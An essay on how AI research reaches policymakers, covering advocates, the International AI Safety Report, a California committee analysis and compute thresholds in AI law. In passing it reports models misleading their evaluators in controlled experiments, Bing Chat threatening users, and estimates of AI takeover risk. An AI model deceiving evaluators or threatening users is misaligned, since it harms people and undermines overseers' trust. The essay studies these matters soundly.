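President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability that Reuel and colleagues had used as an example of where technical experts would be needed. The AI Act still requires powerful models to be evaluated, and the Commission gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026. Some of the tests were still being developed as that date approached. Segerie mentions in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that CeSIA, the French think tank he runs, was helping the AI Office develop evaluations of harmful manipulation. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public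 Policy at the AI Frontier* introduced a new group whose work includes improving how frontier models are tested for government use. Many more people are working on the problem than in 2024, but their work on evaluations, at least, is not finished.

### Outside advisers and witnesses

Researchers who want to keep their jobs can advise part time. Reuel and colleagues mention the EU's scientific panel on AI, a United Nations advisory body, standards committees and public consultations. The adviser's university or company usually keeps paying their salary. These advisers can stay more current with research than a fellow can, so they should be good at spotting outdated claims.

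The weakness of relying on people to carry research into government is that officials decide when to consult them and what to ask. A witness at a congressional hearing gets a few minutes for an opening statement and then answers whatever the members ask. The majority party picks most of the witnesses, so a chair who has already taken a position can find a researcher who shares it. That witness's testimony may be accurate and still give the committee a poor idea of what other researchers in the field think.

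Standards committees give outsiders much longer to talk, but industry supplies most of the technical experts. Reuel and colleagues consider this fairly harmless when everyone wants the same result, as when engineers make electronic devices work together. It is riskier when the committee's text will determine what the experts' employers must do.

People who work between research and government also make the case for longer contact. Oduro and colleagues, who put relationships ahead of translation, write about sociotechnical research, which studies a technology together with its social setting. Three of the four work at Data & Society, a research institute. Oduro's own job is a fair example of what they argue for. According to Data & Society's *Serena Oduro*, it includes managing the organisation's involvement in NIST's US AI Safety Institute, answering agencies' requests for comment and leading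 joint work with other groups.

Their two case studies can show how a relationship helped, but not how often research reaches policymakers without one. People who build such relationships for a living also have some reason to rate them highly. Relationships with institutions may not last, either. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, with different priorities, and its outside partners had to adjust.

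### Advocates and the dispute over political will

Advocates work for campaign groups and think tanks, are paid mostly from donations, and ask politicians for meetings without waiting to be invited. Sometimes very few advocates are enough to get politicians to act. Samuel Buteau, working alone in Canada for the campaign group ControlAI, got members of several parties to sign a statement on the risks of superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. Other advocates spend heavily to reach a wider audience. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a campaign to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans.

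Segerie thinks the field has far too few advocates. He argues that good safety practices already exist but governments do not require them, so another hour of advocacy now does more good than another hour of research. One of his examples is the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which could stop someone from buying the ingredients of a pathogen. Experts have recommended it for years, and the US AI Action Plan mentions it, but it is still not mandatory.

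He thinks governments fail to act because the people in charge don't believe there is a problem. He estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers worldwide have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI.

The evidence for this number is very weak. Segerie based it on his own meetings, mostly in European and international institutions, where he reckons that at least a third of the policymakers he met did not know that serious people consider AI a major danger. He did not survey anyone or list the people in question, and he does not define a serious conversation. His "policymakers" include think-tank staff and leading journalists. The direction of any bias in his sample is unclear, because officials who already know the subject may see no need to meet him, while those with no interest will probably refuse. He admits to a conflict of interest, since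 his think tank does the kind of work he wants funders to support, and tells readers to discount his view for that reason.

His other figures should also be read with caution. The ratio he reports for US AI governance, about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, comes from Green-Lowe, who directed an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. Segerie also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in one. A reader then used a language model to search by meaning and found loss of control or similar concerns in 108, or 7 per cent. Segerie conceded that his search was too narrow, but maintained that fewer than 1 per cent discussed human extinction or disempowerment. Both counts cover organisations that wrote to the UN, so they are weak evidence of what ministers have heard.

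Some evidence suggests that politicians are becoming more aware. By Segerie's own account, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. That was up from a handful in early 2023, but still only about 7 per cent of Congress.

People who think governments are doing too little disagree about why. Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign plan, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most politicians have never heard of the danger, and that other groups waste effort on looking respectable because they assume the hard part is persuasion. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, thinks many officials outside the United States have heard of AGI and dismiss it as an American idea. He also fears that laws passed too early will lock in the wrong rules. Whittlestone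 accepts that better information can increase political interest, but only to a point. She would also develop policies that serve governments' existing aims, such as preparing for cyberattacks, and have others ready for when interest returns.

Politicians may fail to act on a risk because they have never heard of it, because they disagree that it matters, or because they expect to lose votes. A briefing helps in the first case and does much less in the other two. A decent survey of officials could partly settle which reasons matter most. Whether progress requires more research or more political will depends on the measure, so the two sides of that debate disagree less than they seem to. DNA screening mostly needs a government willing to require it, while researchers still need to invent a reliable test for dangerous capabilities.

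Segerie expects little from a single meeting. He cites experiments by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that advocates must return repeatedly. Collins and Evans also recommend long contact, but of a kind in which the outsider asks questions and gets corrected. An advocate can repeat a message for years without that happening. Segerie wants funders to judge the work by how many minds it changes, and by that measure a briefing that drops an awkward condition may score better than one that keeps it. But he also urges advocates to explain their reasons, because officials who adopt a recommendation without understanding it can't defend it later.

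Advocates also understate their concerns. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten groups, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI. The final text named no specific risk, because the drafters feared that officials would stop reading if they saw one they disagreed with. The text may have contained nothing false, but an official could not have learned from it what the groups were worried about. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks and then sent its own submission, which named the risks.

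Even careful advocates pass on numbers that go out of date. Segerie quoted an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that a strong international agreement and a slowdown would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45 per cent to about 7 per cent. Greenblatt replied that he now expected a much smaller reduction, and Segerie added the newer figure of about 19 per cent. The correction was easy because both men were reading the same web page, but anyone who had already given a minister the older number would have had to ask for another meeting to correct it.

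## Reports, briefings and committee analyses

Written documents reach many more officials than advisers and advocates can meet, but reading one gives an official no chance to ask what was left out. The writers decide which conditions on a finding to keep, usually within a length limit. Where the full text, the summary and the original sources are all public, anyone can compare them and check whether the writers kept the right conditions.

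### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park started the *International AI Safety Report* to give policymakers a shared account of the science. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and staff at the UK AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run its secretariat. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. A panel nominated by countries and international organisations then read a combined draft, as did senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The report lists China and India among the nominating countries, but not the United States.

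According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers had full discretion over the content and took up reviewers' comments "where appropriate". Governments have much more control over the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which they approve line by line.

Bengio and colleagues don't explain why they recommend no policies, but the list of contributors suggests that the group could agree much more easily on what a study found than on what a parliament should do about it. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, both in the writing group, have publicly disagreed about how much evidence should come before regulation, and the reviewers include companies that any recommendation would affect.

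The report conveys uncertainty through words such as "likely" and by describing the evidence. In a table of cyber threats, for instance, it judges that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, because the task is clearly within the systems' abilities and several sources report criminals using them. For stolen data and passwords, it considers AI's contribution to have been limited. A shorter text can easily keep the "very likely" and drop the reason, so readers cannot tell a well-supported judgement from a guess.

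Some hedges do survive. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This awkward double negative appears in both the chapter on biological risks and the executive summary, probably because the companies' uncertainty was the main thing to report.

Bengio's team also publishes shorter updates, since a yearly report goes out of date too quickly. The first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), includes a highlight about models that mislead their evaluators. The highlight begins "In controlled experimental conditions" and ends by warning that the implications for real use are very uncertain. It is 71 words long, while a finding about hacking in the 2026 executive summary is 15 words long.

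### How one finding reached the summary

According to the 15-word sentence, an AI agent in one competition identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) present in real software. The competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Its seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help.

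The organisers planted most of the flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems found 54 of those. DARPA first gave the total planted as 70, which puts the share found at 77 per cent, and later corrected it to 63, which raises the share to 86 per cent. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research one of the finalists used, also reports that the seven systems "collectively" found 77 per cent. No single system found that many. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, describe the winning system and credit it with 43 of the original 70, or 61 per cent.

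| Text | Who found the flaws | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's results | Seven systems, counted together | 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 per cent), first reported as 54 of 70 (77 per cent) |
| 2026 report, chapter text | One AI system | 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers introduced, plus some unintended ones |
| 2026 report, box at the start of the chapter | One AI agent | 77 per cent of vulnerabilities in real software, with a place in the top 5 per cent of over 400 teams |
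| 2026 report, executive summary | One AI agent | 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities present in real software |

The mistake about who found the flaws is therefore already in the chapter, which cites both DARPA and Kim and colleagues. DARPA's page doesn't date the correction to the total, so the chapter may have been written before it appeared. The chapter text does mention that the organisers had introduced the flaws and that the systems had conventional security tools. Both are important conditions, and both are missing from the box and the summary.

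Those conditions affect what the number means for cyberattacks. Kim and colleagues combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. In the final round, each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The teams had the source code, and for most tasks the organisers also supplied the small test programs that fuzzing needs. Bengio and colleagues note in the same chapter that results from analysing source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker can't see.

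The ranking in the box can't come from DARPA's final, which had seven teams and no human competitors. It probably comes from *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), which the chapter cites for another point. In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov held a contest in which teams solved security puzzles to uncover hidden strings of text. The best AI team came 20th of 403 registered teams, just inside the top 5 per cent. But only 158 teams solved anything, and among those it was in the top 13 per cent. Petrov and Volkov had also picked puzzles that an AI could solve without connecting to other machines, and aimed for a difficulty at which their own agent would solve about half. In a second contest that month, with more varied puzzles, the best AI team solved 20 of 62 and came 859th of 8,129.

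The box appears to combine two contests into one, so a reader would think that a single agent beat hundreds of human teams at finding flaws in real software. AAP's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, gives only the ranking, which is accurate.

The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), makes the number even harder to interpret. It states that OpenAI's o1 model detected 79 per cent of vulnerabilities "on" the same challenge, but o1 came out in September 2024, a month after the semi-finals, so this must have been a separate test. By DARPA's count, the teams' combined success rate rose from 37 per cent in the semi-finals to 86 per cent in the final, but a reader who compares the editions would see 79 per cent become 77 and conclude that progress had stopped.

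The chapter has plenty of other evidence for its general conclusion that AI systems are good at finding flaws, so none of this undermines it. The number was repeated at every step while its conditions were lost, as the research on trading zones would predict. The confusion of one system with seven is a different kind of error, because specialists made it and a very large group of reviewers missed it. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to compare the claim with the cited page.

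### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for stronger evidence. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes a long time to collect and assess. Governments may entrench a useless or harmful rule if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

To learn whether a model helps novices make biological weapons, researchers run uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. They can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use harmless substitute tasks. According to Bengio and colleagues, early studies found little or no effect, but they had small and perhaps unrepresentative samples and soon went out of date as models improved. A legislature that insists on a large, careful study of the current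 model will probably receive the study after the next model is on sale.

Many people have nevertheless asked for evidence before regulation. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a milder position, asking for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policies. The case for this is fairly strong, since a law against the wrong risk costs money, takes attention away from real risks and can be hard to repeal.

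Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model to stop insulting a group of people, for example, but subtler prejudices remain in how it describes them. And there is no data on a kind of failure that has never happened before; the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

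Casper and colleagues try to resolve the dilemma by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition labeling requirement is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because these rules generate the missing evidence.

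The paper lists 15 goals of this kind. Governments could require developers to register frontier models, assess their risks, allow outside assessments, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a system down. Whistleblowers would get legal protection, and courts could compare a company's records with those of its competitors. By its count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the goals and the United States one.

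Much of the list concerns paperwork because lawyers often advise companies not to write dangers down, in case an opposing lawyer obtains the document. A company legally required to record any danger it finds has a strong motive to fix it before anyone else reads about it.

This is a good answer to people who use uncertainty to argue against any regulation. It answers Bommasani and his co-authors less well, because they asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policies. They also supported incident reporting and monitoring, though they did not say what regulators should do about them. The remaining dispute is partly about which rules count as committal. Casper and colleagues call the cost of mistaken registration "practically negligible", which is plausible if registering only means filling in a form. An outside risk assessment costs more and depends on tests that work, and if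 the tests are poor, the law will produce a lot of evidence that nobody can interpret.

Casper and colleagues also invite readers to guess which of three quotations came from recent opponents of AI regulation and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The quotations do sound alike, but people sometimes ask for more evidence because they need it, and similar wording can't show whether that is so here. A better point in the paper is that five of Bommasani's co-authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had industry ties that their article did not disclose. The article later gained a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. A legislator who received the article as neutral scientific advice would have wanted to know about these ties.

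### The objection that the report is too technical

A summary can also mislead through its choice of subject, even if every finding in it is accurate. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes this complaint about the first edition of the international report. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, belongs to the tradition of system safety, which engineers developed for software in dangerous settings. In that tradition, safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who operate it, their managers and the organisation's goals.

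A model can therefore be reliable while the system around it is unsafe. Suppose a hospital's model recommends the right dose 99 times in 100, and the nurses trust it so much that they stop checking. The model would do very well in tests, but one patient in 100 would still get the wrong dose. The fix might be to change staffing or how the screen displays recommendations, rather than to add a technical safeguard to the model. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms because, in his view, a model can't be made safe in isolation, and a general-purpose model isn't part of any particular system.

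Dobbe found that the first edition's section on managing risk recognised the need for system safety, but that the executive summary did not mention it. An official who read only the summary would have learned about technical methods and their limits, but not that another discipline had worked on the problem for decades.

The 2026 edition addresses part of this objection. Its summary mentions competitive pressure and companies' incentives to keep information private, and it has a chapter on making society more resilient. Dobbe was one of its informal reviewers. But the report also limits its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of capabilities, leaving bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to others. It states this choice openly, and the narrower scope allows more depth on the remaining subjects, but it also makes it easier for a government to treat safety as a matter for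 model developers. Dobbe's conclusion still seems too strong, because some dangerous abilities, such as explaining how to make a toxin, belong to the model wherever someone uses it.

### A committee analysis in California

International reports rarely decide votes. In California, committee staff write an analysis of each bill before its hearing, with a summary, background and the arguments on both sides. One example is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a 23-page analysis for a hearing on 1 July 2026. The bill would set up a state commission to write standards for auditing AI systems.

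The analysis has 12 footnotes, and its sources are easy to sort:

- a 2026 book on auditing AI
- a 2014 academic paper on detecting discrimination by online platforms
- ProPublica's account of how it analysed COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending
- a post by Twitter about its image-cropping tool
- a 2024 policy post by Anthropic and a June 2026 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei
- an NBC News story
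- an Illinois bill and a draft federal bill
- three documents from the governor's office

Staff also quote letters from supporters and opponents, and a framework that Anthropic published with the essay. None of the footnoted sources is a technical study of how to test frontier models.

The background section says that AI "uses algorithms – sets of rules – to transform inputs into outputs". This is defensible, since a computer does follow rules when it runs a model, but most readers will picture rules that somebody wrote, and developers of modern AI mostly don't write them. A legislator with that picture may suppose that an auditor can simply read the rules and see whether they are fair. The analysis later calls AI systems "black boxes" and attributes their opacity to trade secrets.

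The same document contains a better definition, from existing California law, which describes AI as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". The bill uses that wording, so the loose explanation never reached the legal text. It could still affect the debate, because legislators are more likely to remember the simple version.

Quotations from Anthropic and Amodei fill most of two pages. Amodei argues that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to pass technical tests before release. The tests he proposes would apply to models above a compute threshold and cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates research and so speeds up the other three. The accompanying framework sets out how independent evaluators should operate, including that they should have access to unredacted risk reports and be free to publish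 criticism.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes these limits accurately, but SB 813 covers AI systems in general, and much of the surrounding discussion is about bias in ordinary software. An argument for testing a handful of extremely powerful models doesn't automatically support standards for a college admissions program, and the committee doesn't point out the difference. It also describes Anthropic as a "frequent advocate for safety-oriented AI development" without discussing what a large developer might gain from rules modelled on its own framework.

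Staff are more cautious when they explain why earlier auditing bills failed. They quote industry groups' complaints that AI auditing lacked standards and qualified auditors, and call this "a possible explanation". They then infer that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework, which SB 813 would supply. Alternatively, the companies may not have wanted audits and may have chosen the objection that sounded most reasonable.

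### The COMPAS figure

The least accurate sentence in the analysis concerns ten-year-old research. According to that sentence, COMPAS predicted that Black people had "a 77% higher likelihood of recidivism than white individuals", after controlling for prior crimes, age, gender and actual recidivism.

ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, had studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. In the 2016 article that the footnote cites, Jeff Larson and colleagues wrote that Black defendants were "77 percent more likely to be assigned higher risk scores" for violent reoffending. The figure for reoffending of any kind was 45 per cent.

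The most obvious omission is the word "violent", without which the number is wrong for the outcome named. The sentence also changes what the number measures. ProPublica compared how often the tool gave people a medium or high score instead of a low one. If 10 in every 100 white defendants with a certain record got such a score, about 18 in every 100 comparable Black defendants would. This doesn't mean that COMPAS rated any Black defendant 77 per cent more likely to commit a crime. The sentence also omits the county and changes "defendants" to "criminals", though courts had not yet convicted many of them.

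Surprisingly, the analysis reports the controls almost intact. But it then suggests that "race alone" influenced the output, which the controls can't show. The COMPAS questionnaire didn't ask about race, so the remaining gap could come from other answers that differ between groups, such as those about work or relatives' arrests. That may still be unfair, but an auditor would look for the unfairness in those questions instead.

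The sentence reads like a careless paraphrase. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to deceive, and the correct figure of 45 per cent would have supported the argument for outside scrutiny almost as well. SB 813 doesn't depend on the number. Any harm would come from a legislator repeating the error in a debate on a bill about sentencing or bail.

### Fifteen minutes to read

Many officials will never open a 23-page analysis. In a 2026 competition, the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, assumed that an official would have 15 minutes to read. An official can comfortably read four pages, or about 2,000 words, in that time. The writer has to state the problem, recommend something and address the cost and the likely objections, which leaves perhaps one page for evidence.

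A page of about 500 words has room for 33 findings if each takes 15 words, like the sentence on hacking in the international report's summary, but only seven if each takes 71, like the highlight about models that mislead evaluators. An accurate version of the hacking result takes 28 words, which would leave room for 17 such findings: "Seven teams' systems, using AI with standard security tools, together found 54 of 63 flaws that organisers had planted in real software; the best single system found 43." A writer with four pages can keep the conditions attached to each result only by leaving out about half the findings, and a long list of findings looks more impressive.

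Other material is lost because it takes a paragraph to explain. A disagreement between two groups of researchers becomes "some experts" or is left out. The reason for calling something "likely" is cut, and so is any account of what evidence would change the recommendation. Dobbe's objection would be especially hard to fit in, because the reader would have to think about safety differently before getting to any advice.

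Footnotes are also easy to cut, since an official with 15 minutes won't follow them. But the error about COMPAS was easy to trace because the sentence had a footnote, which a four-page brief would probably have left out.

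## Compute thresholds: how an estimate became a legal number

Short briefings tend to include numbers but leave out the conditions attached to them. The best-known numbers in AI law are amounts of training compute. Two of them, 10^25 FLOP in Europe and 10^26 FLOP in California, largely determine which developers have the heaviest duties. Researchers had good reasons for suggesting that laws measure compute, but the laws contain no explanation for either number.

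### What compute predicts

Researchers who train many models of different sizes find that models trained with more compute have, on average, a lower loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. This regular pattern is known as a scaling law. Researchers can't tell from a scaling law which abilities a particular model will have.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, link compute to risk through a chain of three correlations. More compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones at some tasks, and a capability can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well institutions can respond. They therefore call compute "a very crude proxy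 for risk", though they support using it.

For an ordinary language model, developers can estimate the compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

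Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta released models of roughly these sizes in 2024.

| Rule | Line in FLOP | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
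| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | 10^23, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Over | Over |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Under | Over |
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | Under | Under |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10^26, plus a cost of at least $100 million | Under | Under |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Under | Under |
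| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The same two lines as SB 53 | Under | Under |

The smaller model would need almost 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^25, and the larger one about 41 trillion to reach 10^26. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but they don't think the details matter much while the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a regulator watching the whole industry, but for a company whose estimate is 9.5 × 10^24, the method of measurement could decide whether its model crosses the 10^25 threshold.

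### Where the numbers came from

The 10^26 threshold first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Developers of models above it had to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. A lower threshold, 10^23, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to Heim and Koessler, the order's thresholds were meant to capture future models, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26.

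The EU chose its threshold near the end of the negotiations. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes whether to regulate foundation models at all as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the final talks. The provisional agreement of December 2023 introduced a new category, "systemic risk". At a press conference soon afterwards, the European Commission said it had picked 10^25 to include important generative models, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply*. The Commission left companies to work out whether their own models qualified.

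Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found that none of the policies justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a smaller or larger number. The most likely explanation is that each number was chosen relative to the models of the time. Heim and Koessler put the frontier in mid-2024 between 10^25 and 10^26, with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra among the models estimated to be above 10^25. The American threshold of 10^26 was therefore just above every existing model, and the European threshold of 10^25 was just below the best ones. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* supports this explanation by describing 10^25 as a way to capture the most advanced models. Neither number came from an experiment showing that models become dangerous at that amount of compute.

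The 10^23 FLOP threshold in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which help developers decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, is easier to trace. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act mentions models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. By the formula, training a billion-parameter model with 10^23 FLOP takes about 17 trillion tokens. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, which would be 1.7 trillion tokens. The change in effect raised the amount of data that counts as "large" tenfold.

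Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), a law firm's summary, muddles even this explanation. It puts the sentence about a billion parameters straight after the 10^25 threshold, as though it explained that number. By the formula, a billion-parameter model would need about 1,700 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, but a reader who doesn't know the formula would almost certainly miss the mistake.

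### A filter for closer inspection

Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds mostly on practical grounds. A developer knows the approximate figure before training, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing how the model works. With a given training method, a developer can't cut the compute without also making the model less capable. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities.

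Heim and Koessler recommend a compute threshold only as an "initial filter". Crossing it should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the safeguards the developer needs should depend on the results. Some precautions could apply from the start, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Similarly, when a contaminant passes a concentration set by American environmental regulators, the site is studied more fully. Heim and Koessler also think that most rules on AI, including those on discrimination, privacy and copyright, shouldn't depend on compute.

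Hooker is much harsher, calling compute thresholds "as currently implemented" shortsighted and likely to fail. Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion, so by the formula Falcon took roughly five times as much compute, even though it has about 22 times as many parameters. The example still supports Hooker, but less strongly than it would if compute depended on parameters alone.

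Other parts of Hooker's argument don't depend on such comparisons. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, do grow with scale, but they appear far below 10^25. Hooker asks governments to say openly which future dangers they have in mind. She would replace the fixed threshold with one adjusted each year to the models released, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

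The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest, and Heim and Koessler cite Hooker when they call compute a crude proxy. They disagree about whether the models trained with the most compute are the right place to look for new dangers. A small new model that beats a large old one doesn't settle this, because the most capable model of the year may still be one of the largest. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, argues that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Hooker's evidence matters more if the aim is to catch every model above some fixed level of danger, since newer models can reach that level with less compute than older ones needed.

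Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which sells language models and has an interest in where compute thresholds are set. Cohere turned the essay into a short guide for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*. The guide's recommendations are milder than the essay's conclusion, advising policymakers that they "could consider" alternative or complementary approaches. On this point, the guide is closer to Heim and Koessler than the essay is.

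### Where the number came to mean danger

The American order mostly kept compute as a filter, since developers had to report models above 10^26. The AI Act does too, but with more complicated rules. It presumes that a model above 10^25 has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, but the developer can present evidence that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. Developers of models above the threshold must reduce risks, which goes beyond inspection, but Heim and Koessler think the code of practice can tie particular safeguards to test results.

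The category's name can mislead, however. A model above the threshold is legally a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which sounds like the result of an investigation. Techzine explained systemic risks as ones that could set off a domino effect and bring down the economy, which is roughly what the phrase means in banking. The European Commission's own examples are help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model. Readers who know the term from the 2008 financial crisis could easily misunderstand which dangers are meant.

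KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 news report, described the American threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", but the order counted the total over the whole of training. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a computer would need 250 billion chips to do 10^26 a second. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a law firm's note, makes the same mistake about 10^23. Research on trading zones suggests that numbers should survive translation while their conditions go missing, but in these two documents the unit was wrong even though the digits were right.

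In the debate over SB 1047, both sides came close to treating 10^26 as a property of dangerous models. The investor Ben Horowitz asked, according to KSL, what would happen if a model that size was needed to cure cancer. The threshold only determined which models the bill covered, so it would have been more useful to ask what the bill required of them. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, defended the threshold as a clear way to exclude models known to lack the ability to cause critical harm. Developers' tests of the models then available supported him, but they couldn't show that a better-designed model of the same size would be harmless two years later.

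*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could also treat compute as one indicator of whether a developer should have foreseen some harm. Heim and Koessler say that liability after the fact should "of course not hinge on compute thresholds". Their position seems safer, because a court can look at what the model did and what its developer knew. It therefore has much less need for an estimate that was useful mainly because it was available in advance.

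### Why later laws count revenue

As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold applies to smaller and smaller organisations. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and one of 10^25 about $7 million. They cite research in which the compute a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. If that continues, the $70 million run will cost $7 million after about seven years. Horowitz made a related complaint that SB 1047 wrongly assumed only a handful of big companies would build the most capable models.

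SB 1047 dealt with this by also requiring that a run cost at least $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, the cost test was stricter than the compute test, since a run could pass 10^26 operations and cost only $70 million. But training costs are hard to estimate. Heim and Koessler assume cheap chip rental and leave out staff and earlier experiments, while the European Commission puts the cost of a run of only 10^25 at tens of millions of euros. A developer near the cost threshold would have had some choice about which estimate to use.

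SB 53 uses revenue instead. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has some duties, but the heavier ones apply only if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million the year before. New York's amended RAISE Act copies this rule. Accountants already calculate revenue, and it's a fair guide to which developers can afford a compliance department. The AI Act has no revenue test for these models, but it presumes that a model has a large market impact if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

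A company's revenue doesn't indicate what its models can do. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment and no product could train a model above 10^26 operations and avoid California's heavier duties. This is a gap in the law, but it doesn't distort research, because nobody presents revenue as a measure of danger.

### What has happened to the proxy by 2026

By July 2024, only one developer had officially reported a model above 10^25 available in the EU, though Heim and Koessler thought there might be a handful of others. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) cites a count of more than 30 from the research group Epoch AI. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. All such counts rely partly on estimates because many developers don't publish their compute.

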